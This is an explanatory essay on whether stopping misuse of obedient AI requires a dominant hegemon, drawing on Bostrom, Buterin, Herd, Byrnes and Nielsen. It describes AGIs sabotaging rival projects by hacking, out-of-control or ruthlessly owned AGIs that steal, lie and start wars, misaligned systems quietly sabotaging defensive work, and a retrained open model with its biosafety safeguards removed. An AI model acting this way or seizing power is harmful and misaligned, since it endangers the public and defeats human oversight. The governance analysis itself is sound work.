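# Whether stopping the misuse of aligned AI requires a hegemon

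## What the question asks

Alignment, in AI safety research, is the problem of making an AI system reliably do what the people running it intend. Solving it would remove the danger of a capable system pursuing its own aims, but an aligned system would still do what a terrorist, or a general planning a coup, wanted. If many states, companies and private groups run such systems, some of these operators will want to do harm, and writers on AI governance disagree about who could stop them. Some think that only a hegemon, one power dominant over all the others, could prevent a catastrophe. Others think that many well-defended actors can keep each other safe, and that a hegemon would itself be dangerous.

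Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes the starting assumption concrete in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He pictures advanced AI as a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and supposes that they all follow instructions and that anyone can rent some of them. Small groups could still use them to destroy, and large actors could still use them to seize power. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks that talk of AI going rogue has led people to overlook these dangers. His *ASI existential risk* (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will confer, along with the lower barriers to dangerous technology. It adds that much alignment work brings catastrophic capabilities closer.

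### Obedient AI, and who holds power over whom

*Aligned AI*, in this debate, is AI that does what its operator intends, whether or not the operator's aims are good. *Misuse* is an operator's deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm to others. Some researchers instead use "aligned" to mean AI with good values of its own, which would refuse to help a terrorist. There are reasons to expect obedient AI to come first. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that people who run AI projects tend to like power and to prefer their own values to humanity's average. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* argues that obedience looks much easier for developers to achieve from their current position.

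Commercial models refuse some requests. Anthropic also runs filters that block output related to biological weapons, which Amodei says make up close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. But such safeguards work only while someone other than the would-be attacker controls the system. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model, which made it far more helpful for making pandemic agents. So the hard case is an operator who has a copy of the model and can remove any safeguards its makers built in.

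How much anyone could do about such an operator depends on how power is distributed. In a *multipolar world*, several actors hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest; they restrain each other, if at all, through a balance of power. In a *governing coalition*, a small group of powers jointly enforces rules that no member could impose alone. A *hegemon* is one actor strong enough to set and enforce security rules on all the others, which remain separate actors. Power is most concentrated in a *singleton*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world government, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could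 challenge.

The step from hegemon to singleton matters because a mistake in building a singleton could be permanent. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be stable forever, whereas others can overtake a hegemon or wait for it to decline.

Coalitions are hard to place on this scale, because a coalition may look just like a hegemon to outsiders while its members still balance against each other. Some of the disagreement over hegemony comes from this ambiguity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wants international coordination to govern the most advanced AI. He grants in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo 2025) that this is "one hegemon", but only in about the sense that the UN Security Council is. Amodei hopes for a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies with enough of a lead in AI to contain autocracies, which is much closer to hegemony in the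 full sense.

The present world lies toward the multipolar end. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom calls its situation the *semi-anarchic default condition*, which has three features. States cannot reliably intercept every individual or small group that plans something terrible. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few actors would destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them. Bostrom calls these actors the apocalyptic residual; a plainer name is *residual attackers*. He hypothesizes that at some level of technology, this condition makes devastation extremely likely.

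### Two threats that call for different answers

An attack by a major power on its rivals and an attack by a small group on everyone have different causes, but arguments about misuse often conflate them.

Ordinary motives such as fear, ambition or the expectation of profit are enough to make a major power attack if attacking looks better than waiting. Bostrom illustrates this with the Cold War. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could absorb a nuclear strike and still retaliate, largely because neither could find all of the other's submarines. Strategists widely credit this with stabilizing the rivalry. If submarines had been easy to track, whichever side fired first might have come through relatively unscathed, and mutual fear could have pushed ordinary leaders into war. Easier tracking would have changed the incentives to attack without making the bombs any easier to build.

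The danger from small groups comes from the number of people who have the means. Bostrom remarks that if one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, a handful of such actors would be little cause for alarm. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If ten million people could make a weapon, about ten of them would use it at the same rate. The rate is only an illustration, but the point doesn't depend on its exact value.

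Until now, the need for skill has limited the number of people both able and willing to kill on a large scale. Amodei observes that someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, and that such people rarely want to kill at random. One exception was the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made sarin nerve gas and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Capable AI would give a specialist's ability to people who have the motive but lack the training. Amodei concedes that most disturbed loners might lack the patience for a process lasting months, but he doesn't want to rely on that, since ideological terrorists have shown plenty of patience.

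A balance of power works against the major-power threat by changing incentives. Deterrence needs an attacker who has something to lose, whom the victim can identify, and who believes that retaliation will follow. A government has cities, territory and data centers to lose. A residual attacker, by definition, will accept ruin, and may be untraceable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, base their proposal on this difference. They expect rival states to deter each other's bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage the AI projects involved. For "rogue actors", their term for terrorist groups and small pariah states, they propose withholding the capability itself by tracking advanced chips, guarding the models and screening user requests.

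That contrast may not hold. AI might weaken deterrence between major powers, and Amodei suggests it could do so by finding submarines, blinding the satellites that detect launches, or subduing a country through surveillance and propaganda so gradually that no moment ever seems to justify a nuclear response. A small group might also use AI to become a major power. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers obedient AIs that can improve themselves without limit. Anyone who owned one could order it to hide, build its own factories and strike once it had outgrown every rival. The essay concludes that humanity might survive for a while if a few governments held a handful of such systems, but not if they spread widely. That conclusion holds only if an AI can grow in secret. If real power still requires large amounts of chips, electricity and labor, which are hard to conceal, small groups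 will remain much weaker than major powers.

The remedies also conflict. A hegemon might be the best protection against small groups, but a major power whose attack succeeds becomes a hegemon. Amodei thinks the seizure of power is probably substantially more worrying than destruction by small groups. Someone who worries more about small groups will find hegemony easier to accept.

### What attack and defense cost

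Both sides appeal to the *offense-defense balance*, which compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of stopping it. The idea comes from the study of land war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones in which a state must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, so the balance is 3:1. Defense is cheaper in this case, so the contest is *defense-dominant*. If $200,000 were enough to beat the same defender, the balance would be 1:5 and the contest would be *offense-dominant*.

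There is no single offense-defense balance for AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that the balance depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the actors involved, and in their formal model it can change as both sides spend more. Amodei considers biology the worst case, because a pathogen spreads by itself while defenders have to quickly organize detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations. He is more hopeful about computer security, where defense might keep pace with attack if people invest in it properly.

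How well a defense works depends as much on the attacker's objective as on the weapon. Suppose that air filters and early detection cut the deaths from an engineered epidemic by nine tenths. A major power that needed to disable a rival completely would fail, and may never try, but a small terrorist group that wanted to kill as many people as possible may still consider the attack a success. The ratio also compares one attacker with one defender, whereas a city faces everyone who might attack it. If a single successful attack would be catastrophic, good odds against each attacker are not enough.

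Defenders can spend money on hardening or suppression. *Hardening* makes targets difficult to harm, with better software, air filtering or vaccines. *Suppression* means finding and stopping attackers, or denying them the means, before they strike. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls these "armor the sheep" and "hunt down all the wolves", and wants a larger share of the effort to go to the first. Fire safety is an encouraging precedent for hardening. Nielsen notes that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on it as of 2014, on materials, building codes and alarms, and that nobody tried to make matches that couldn't burn down houses. Kokotajlo replies that societies hunt down murderers because body armor for everybody isn't feasible, and he would choose between the two approaches case by case.

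Whether stopping misuse requires a hegemon depends partly on whether countries protect the targets or suppress the attackers. A country can harden its own buildings and networks without anyone's permission, but to suppress an attacker in another country, it needs that country's help or the power to override its refusal.

### The two positions

The case for a hegemon starts from the claim that as AI makes mass destruction easier, more people will be able to cause it, including some whom no threat deters. Where hardening targets is too slow or incomplete, someone has to stop these people before they act, and has to do so everywhere, because a single unpoliced territory could be enough for an attack. Independent states guard their secrets and distrust inspectors, so only an actor that can enforce rules on all of them could police every territory. Supporters of this view can still see a hegemon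 as dangerous. Bostrom, who thinks that general protection against such technologies would take worldwide real-time surveillance, also warns that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it.

The case for many defenders starts from the fact that AI strengthens defense too. If several actors stay close to the frontier, each can find the flaws in its own software, watch for new pathogens and protect its own people. Buterin argues that defense becomes unrealistic precisely when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. Building a hegemon on purpose would then create the condition under which defense fails, and nobody could resist if the hegemon turned out badly. On this view, safety comes from hardening defenses and spreading capability widely enough that no one can dominate.

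Buterin was responding to a scenario in which the leading AI is *misaligned*, and assuming aligned AI changes his argument in two ways. It removes one of Kokotajlo's main objections, that misaligned systems would quietly sabotage the defensive technology people asked them to build. But Buterin's essay concerns an attacker that wants to win, which partial defenses can discourage. Spreading obedient AI widely also equips people who would be satisfied with destruction alone, and partial defenses may not discourage them.

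### The assumptions that decide between them

Much of the disagreement comes down to five matters of fact, or of forecast.

Nielsen treats the world's vulnerability as a spectrum. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks that in 2026 bioengineering plausibly puts world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. Deterrence and treaties have a chance if only a dozen actors can attack, but if millions can, the case for relying on many defenders instead of a hegemon rests almost entirely on hardening.

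**How much damage one successful attack does.** Bostrom compares two projects that each take five semi-skilled people a year. One produces a single bulky nuclear bomb, and most cities would probably survive in a world where such teams exist. The other produces a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, so one team is enough to cause a global catastrophe. A society can learn from attacks it survives, so it can proceed by trial and error when the harms are smaller.

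**Whether defense can be local.** A household can filter its own air, but many households must act at once to stop an epidemic. Buterin accepts that protecting more than a small community requires collective measures, and that these depend on physical security remaining under local authorities whom the strongest power does not control. The case for someone who can compel precautions grows stronger the more one actor's safety depends on its neighbors taking them.

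*Lag* is the time by which a follower's AI trails the leader's. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay fixed, while faster-than-exponential growth widens even a small lead. Kokotajlo fears that during rapid progress six months would be too far behind. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, since building physical infrastructure would take years anyway. Against small groups, however, a long lag helps because it gives defenders time to prepare before everyone has the same capability. A world of many defenders would therefore do best with a short lag between major powers and a long one between them and everyone else.

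The answer depends partly on whether anyone can identify the attacker. Deterrence requires identifying who carried out an attack, and suppression requires identifying a suspect before it happens. Identification can take years. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20. AI could help investigators read the traces that attackers leave, but it could also help attackers leave fewer. Hardening is the one defense that works without identifying anyone, since a filter stops a pathogen no matter who released it.

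## The argument that only a hegemon can stop misuse

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. Nobody has yet pulled out a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and he points out that we can't uninvent a technology.

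Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has by then sufficiently left the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, policing and global governance are weak and people's motives vary widely. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom sets the bar below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be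 unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### If nuclear bombs had been easy to make

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

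Szilard would first consider secrecy, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Suppose he convinced the US government to close every physics department. The dismissed students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. The government could confiscate glass and batteries, but shards would remain for years and people would hide what they had. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live with paid informants, police raids and summary execution for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

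The story removes the bottleneck that has made nuclear weapons controllable. Treaties have helped keep most countries from getting them, but the treaties work because fissile material is scarce and hard to produce in secret. A future weapon that needs only common materials and knowledge would have no comparable bottleneck.

### Policing and global governance

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, which call for different remedies.

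| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that residual attackers devastate civilization | Bombs made of glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing, plus global governance where some states won't police |
| 2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker nearly unscathed | Global governance |
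| 2b | A great many actors gain from a slightly harmful action, and the harm adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning users set off a disaster | A physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter | More caution from the first to get there, if nobody reckless follows |

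Misuse of aligned AI by small groups would be a Type-1 problem, and misuse by major powers would be Type-2a.

Bostrom argues for policing and governance by ruling out the alternatives. Halting technological development would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere, which he considers a catastrophe in itself, though he favors slowing the most dangerous work relative to protective work. Changing people's motives wouldn't help much against Type-1 threats. He estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows in advance how destructive the technology will be, and if one person can kill everyone, a single remaining attacker is enough. Deterrence also fails against people who don't mind getting caught.

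The remaining way to stop Type-1 threats is to catch people while they are still preparing. Bostrom illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing, and an officer watches the feed if something looks suspicious. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. He calls the device a "freedom tag" and says the Orwellian name is intentional.

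Every country would need such policing. A state that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else, much as a failed state does when it shelters pirates, and someone would have to compel it. Bostrom says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower would in theory suffice if it became so dominant that it could impose a stabilization scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency. He says the same of powerful multilateral institutions, so his argument requires enforcement that reaches every country but not necessarily a hegemon.

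A hegemon could at least act quickly. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, yet decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament. A black ball might allow much less time. Bostrom imagines a biology lab publishing a result one week and a blogger explaining the next how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. A surveillance system takes years to build, so it would have to exist beforehand, at least on standby. He admits that this means building "turnkey totalitarianism" and hoping that nobody uses it.

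In his paper, he does not judge whether all this would be desirable. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and a captured world government could end political progress. He says almost nothing more about such downsides because he considers them well known, but he adds a less familiar one. The bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations, so stronger domestic control might make major-power conflict worse unless something also settles disputes between states. If so, policing strong enough to stop small groups would increase the need for governance above the state.

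### The same argument with obedient AI

Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. The owners of the first obedient AGIs could attempt a *pivotal act*, an intervention that prevents anyone else from building a rival system. If AI improves gradually, however, early AGIs will have no miraculous way to do this. They would have to sabotage other projects by hacking and then watch the world for new ones, and this strategy might fail or lead to nuclear war. If the owners hold back, more groups will acquire AGIs that can improve themselves, until somebody attacks.

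Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although all would be better off cooperating. This game has only one round, because the first successful attack ends it, so nobody can punish the attacker in a later round. The comparison depends on the first attacker usually winning. If the victims could still retaliate, attacking would no longer be the best choice and the situation would look more like nuclear deterrence, which Herd notes has held so far with nine participants. Herd also quotes another writer, Eli Tyre, who says a pivotal act is necessary if conflict between AI systems is decided by a weapon that favors the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that someone can develop and deploy cheaply or quietly. Tyre thinks such a weapon is likely because attackers will look for these properties. They may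 not find a weapon that has them all, however.

After readers had responded, Herd came to expect that the first group with an AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even at considerable risk. Herd hopes that the first governments to have AGI will instead declare a moratorium on further development, share the benefits so that others accept it, and use their own systems to enforce it. Those governments would form a governing coalition rather than a hegemon. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that "pivotal act" can mean either taking control of the world forever or stopping anyone else from taking control for the foreseeable future. The second may be much easier.

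Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that in many scenarios well-behaved AGIs would fail to contain bad ones. This responds to a natural objection to Herd, that defenders will have AGIs too. Attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust even good AGIs with the power they would need, and the defenders may lack resources. Byrnes doubts that cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough, which leaves extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or giving the job of defense to a friendly AGI that its makers could not correct.

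Byrnes is writing about AI that has escaped human control, but much of the reasoning also applies to the misuse of obedient AI. Elsewhere Byrnes lists the advantages of an out-of-control AGI: it can steal, lie and start wars, and it doesn't have to coordinate people who disagree. An obedient AGI with a ruthless owner has most of these advantages too. Max Ra, commenting on that list, expects people to be very hostile to any AGI that nobody has verified to be good or that turns out to cheat. This objection is fair for an escaped system, which has to find its own money and hardware, but it is weaker when the AGI works for someone who already has a bank account and a business that can serve as cover.

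Defenders also have to obey the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers which organizations might operate a defensive AI. A security company has few powers outside its clients' systems. Police must generally wait for a crime and can act only on their own territory, and if an army intervenes abroad, the other country may treat it as an act of war. Defenders have compensating advantages, such as legal access to money, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities, but borders restrict them more than they restrict attackers. A hegemon with authority everywhere wouldn't have this problem, but neither would police forces whose governments had agreed in advance to let them act across borders.

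*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that if even one cheap weapon can destroy civilization and no defense against it is practical, the only remedy is to prevent its spread, which requires a central authority stronger than everyone else. The essay adds that training a given AI system gets cheaper as algorithms improve, so the longer enforcement is delayed, the more people it must cover and the more intrusive it becomes. The essay describes this authority as a coalition of the United States and China. Other people could still use advanced AI, for example to design medicines, but only in versions that the coalition had made unable to help with weapons.

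To support its pessimism about defense, the essay claims that as threats and attackers multiply, spending on defense must grow exponentially while spending on offense grows linearly. It bases this on examples: an attacker can release two pandemics at once more cheaply than a defender can prepare for both, or avoid missile interceptors by putting a bomb in a shipping container. These examples don't show exponential growth, because preparing for ten separate threats may cost ten times as much as preparing for one, or less if the same air filters and hospitals help against several. They do show that attackers can get around a defense, so a single threat with no affordable defense may matter more than nine others that can be defended against affordably.

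### The arithmetic of residual attackers

Suppose that *N* groups are capable of a catastrophic attack, and that each independently succeeds in a given year with probability *q*. Each group's chance of not succeeding that year is 1 − *q*. The chance that none of them succeeds is therefore (1 − *q*)^*N*, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

With 1,000 groups and a *q* of 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one successful attack is 63 percent a year. *q* covers everything that has to go right for the attacker. It would be 0.1 percent if, for example, one group in a hundred wanted to attack in a given year, half of those escaped the police, and one in five of the remaining attacks got past the defenses. Policing lowers the share of attackers who escape, hardening lowers the share of attacks that get past the defenses, and restricting access lowers *N*, the number of groups.

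| Measure | *N* | *q* | Chance of a success in 1 year | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Hardening cuts *q* tenfold | 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Access control cuts *N* tenfold | 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Both | 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |

The two tenfold cuts have the same effect because, when *q* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *N* times *q*, the expected number of successes per year. In the last column, though, a tenfold cut only makes the disaster take about ten times as long to arrive. To keep the risk below 1 percent for a century, the expected number of successes would have to fall from one a year to about one in ten thousand years.

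The physician John Sotos had already built a model of this kind in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), which multiplies the number of people able to end civilization by the yearly chance that each of them does it. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos works an example in which 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, and civilization has a median remaining life of 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years. If the number of biologists started at 3,000 and grew by 2 percent a year, the median would be about 86 years under the 2017 paper's formula. Adding one malevolent superintelligence, no more likely to strike than each biologist, to the original 3,000 would shorten the 231 years by only 28 days. Sotos concludes that specialized software that gives many more people the ability to end civilization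 is a more urgent danger than superintelligence.

The model's inputs are much less certain than its mathematics. To estimate how many people could exploit some future genetic technique, Sotos counted the people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years, and found about 180,000. If each has a one in ten million chance per year of using the technique to end civilization, the median lifetime of a civilization is 39 years. At one in a million, it is under four. No one knows which rate is closer, or whether publishing five papers has anything to do with being able to end civilization. The model also assumes that the weapon never fails once someone triggers it. Sotos points out that averages can mislead, since a single person who learns the technique in order to use it brings the expected lifetime close to zero.

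Doubt about whether such an attack is possible at all, by contrast, lowers the estimated risk. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 0.2 percent or zero. The average is still 0.1 percent, but the risk for 1,000 groups falls from 63 to 43 percent, because in half the cases there is no danger however many groups there are.

### What the argument still has to show

The formula gives the same result no matter who lowers *N* and *q*, so it doesn't by itself imply that a hegemon is necessary. To reach that conclusion, one must also show that hardening can't lower *q* far enough and that only a dominant power could restrict access or catch the attackers.

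How far hardening can go depends on the weapon, but Bostrom's definitions make his conclusion look stronger than it is. He defines a Type-1 vulnerability as a technology that makes devastation extremely likely under present conditions. If affordable vaccines or air filters would prevent the devastation, the technology was never a vulnerability in this sense. So the claim that a Type-1 vulnerability calls for extraordinary policing is close to true by definition, and the factual question is whether any such technology exists. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, reaches a related conclusion. He once thought that the laws of physics and the existing level of technology settled whether cheap recipes for catastrophe were possible, but he later decided that it also depended on accidental facts about the world. For example, whether a microbe causes a pandemic depends on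 the immune systems it meets.

The case for a hegemon is stronger when it comes to access, because some countries may refuse to join a treaty. Suppose again that there are 1,000 groups, and that a treaty cuts their number by a factor of 100, but only in countries that are home to 950 of them. Nine or ten groups remain in those countries, and all 50 remain in the countries that refused. The yearly risk is about 6 percent, compared with 1 percent if every country had complied, and most of it comes from the countries that refused. It would be higher still if attackers moved there. Bostrom observes that American institutions must vet the people who handle dangerous pathogens, but that without global coordination an attacker can go to a country with laxer rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly warns that national regulation of AI may be ineffective even at home, because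 people can use AI products across borders.

Companies and ordinary governments can still restrict a good deal without dominating anyone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a developer can keep dangerous capabilities from bad actors by protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), training the model to refuse, and adding further safeguards when people use it. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell synthetic DNA as a service, so that nobody needs a synthesis machine of their own. These measures work as long as few people can build the models or make the machines. If cheaper training and leaked weights end that scarcity, the measures will have provided time for hardening, but the argument for a hegemon becomes much stronger if hardening hasn't caught up by then.

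The benefit of a tenfold cut also depends on how many capable groups there are. The example above begins with one expected success a year, where such a cut makes a large difference. With a million capable groups and the same *q*, there would be a thousand successes a year, and cutting them to a hundred would save nobody if one success is enough. With ten groups, the yearly risk is only 1 percent before any cut. Hardening and access control do the most good between these extremes, so someone convinced that there will be a million capable groups will find both inadequate.

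### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that technology is letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. People often say this of guns, germs, aircraft and hacking, but he has yet to see a data series that shows it for any of them. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who maintains that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of the lethality of weapons and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Total lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

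This is good evidence against a steady trend up to 2018, but weaker evidence about a future in which a small group can rent the equivalent of a large support team.

A trend line can't include inventions that nobody has made yet, either. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and said, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. He couldn't have learned otherwise by studying earlier explosives. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface of magnesium sand, each grain coated in a thin protective layer. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would find the idea far-fetched, until they learned enough chemistry to start one that consumed everything. He hasn't done the detailed calculations, and the example shows only that a world could be vulnerable without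 anyone suspecting it.

But this reply would work equally well in a safe world. Nielsen concedes that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way. Inventing a black ball would refute its rough opposite, his Friendly World Hypothesis, but wouldn't show that disaster was nearly inevitable. Given this kind of uncertainty, Hanson thinks that extreme cases make bad law, and that it may be very hard to weigh unlikely catastrophes that more governance might prevent against unlikely ones it might cause. He would like someone to look for neglected drawbacks of stronger governance as hard as Bostrom looked for neglected benefits.

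### A competent and benign enforcer

The same arithmetic applies to a hegemon. If its police stopped nine attempts in ten, they would cut *q* tenfold, as the hardening in the table did. To reach 1 percent per century by policing alone, they would have to stop all but one attempt in ten thousand. Bostrom accordingly asks for "extremely high reliability", and no police force has come near it. A system that watches everyone also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, somebody would have to investigate about 8,000 innocent people daily in a population of eight billion. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He may be right about the public, but the ratio suggests that he expects the system to be inaccurate.

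If the enforcer keeps dangerous weapons to coerce others, its own officers also become capable actors and belong in *N*. Bostrom notes that the United States reportedly delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several levels down the chain of command during the Cold War, and that the plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases during the coup.

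An institution able to suppress mass-casualty attacks might use its powers on political opponents instead. Bostrom's main answer is to divide control, so that the surveillance system works only if several independent parties agree, and each party sees only the information it needs. He adds that a well-meant system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. Nielsen considers how to design what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning surveillance with very strong guarantees of liberty, though not literally mathematical proof. He is encouraged that past surveillance systems had little outside oversight and almost no competition, because this leaves many obvious improvements untried. He also thinks surveillance tends more naturally toward monopoly than computing does. He leaves the design itself to future work.

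In his 2025 essay, Nielsen argues that unless a single organization with aligned superintelligence rises to "totalitarian dominance", others will build their own and some of them will come into conflict. He calls this a recipe for disaster without forms of governance that barely exist today. He prefers developing that governance, along with defenses spread across society, to dominance by one organization. He finds some hope in history. Someone in 5,000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would have expected ruin, he writes, but law and democracy developed instead. Still, he thinks it foolish to count on institutions improving fast enough this time.

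One commenter on *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* rejects the whole project, arguing that ordinary people gained political power because firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that they will lose it if only the strongest can threaten anyone. The commenter says a small group will never be able to defeat an army but should be able to hurt one. That ability might restrain rulers when the weapons are rifles. But giving small groups the means to engineer pandemics would also equip the residual attackers, who would harm the public rather than an army.

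Whether a hegemon is worth its risks depends heavily on the alternative. Suppose a hegemon reduces the yearly risk from small groups to 1 percent, but has a 5 percent chance each year of causing an equally bad disaster, for a total of about 6 percent. That is far better than 63 percent and somewhat better than the 9.5 percent with either hardening or access control alone, but much worse than the 1 percent with both. The hegemon's disaster may also be the worse of the two, since Bostrom fears that a captured world government might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

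## The argument that many well-defended actors can be safe

Nobody would have to accept the dangers of a hegemon if hardening and limits on access could lower the risk of misuse far enough. Vitalik Buterin's program for lowering that risk is *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which he introduced in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin 2023). He agrees with the investor Marc Andreessen, who had recently published a manifesto calling for renewed enthusiasm about technology, that technology has done far more good than harm, but he thinks its direction matters as well as its speed. He wants engineers and funders to favor inventions that make it easier to protect people over those that make it easier to attack them. The "d" also stands for decentralization and democracy, because he wants defenses that people can use without relying on a powerful central authority.

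### Building the defenses first

Many of these defenses would be useful even if nobody attacked. Buterin thinks most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, so he wants tools that let people live without long-distance trade. To defend against pandemics, he wants cleaner indoor air, early detection, and vaccines that people could make locally and take as a nasal spray within a month of an outbreak. He likes Community Notes as a defense against misinformation. This system adds a correction to a social media post when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction.

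His evidence that computers can be secure comes from cryptocurrency. Anyone who could break into the owners' digital wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of the money has not been stolen in over a decade. That record is encouraging, but some thefts do succeed, and each one hurts only the owners of that wallet. The same success rate would be much less comforting if one break-in could start a pandemic.

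Defenders could also restrict access without watching everyone. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. Buterin gives the example of a person proving that they are a citizen of some country without revealing which citizen they are. A company selling synthetic DNA might use one to check that a customer had a license, without keeping a file on every biologist. This check would stop unlicensed buyers, but not a licensed biologist who wanted to start a plague.

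Buterin expects good defenses to make countries freer. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its provinces and decides major questions by referendum, and he thinks it has survived partly because mountains make it hard to invade. He thinks the open Eurasian steppe produced the opposite kind of government. He applies the same reasoning to the internet: the more secure it is, the less reason governments have to invade people's privacy to catch every hacker. The geographical examples are suggestive at best, since Buterin also credits Switzerland's political skill, and mountains that stop an army wouldn't stop a small group with a pathogen.

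### What AI would do for a hegemon

Buterin uses the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away" to explain why past despots never had complete control. They couldn't watch everyone, and they had to rely on local officials who had aims of their own. AI could do the watching and replace both the officials and the soldiers, who have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd or start a war. A regime with all of these advantages might never fall, because its opponents would have nowhere to regroup.

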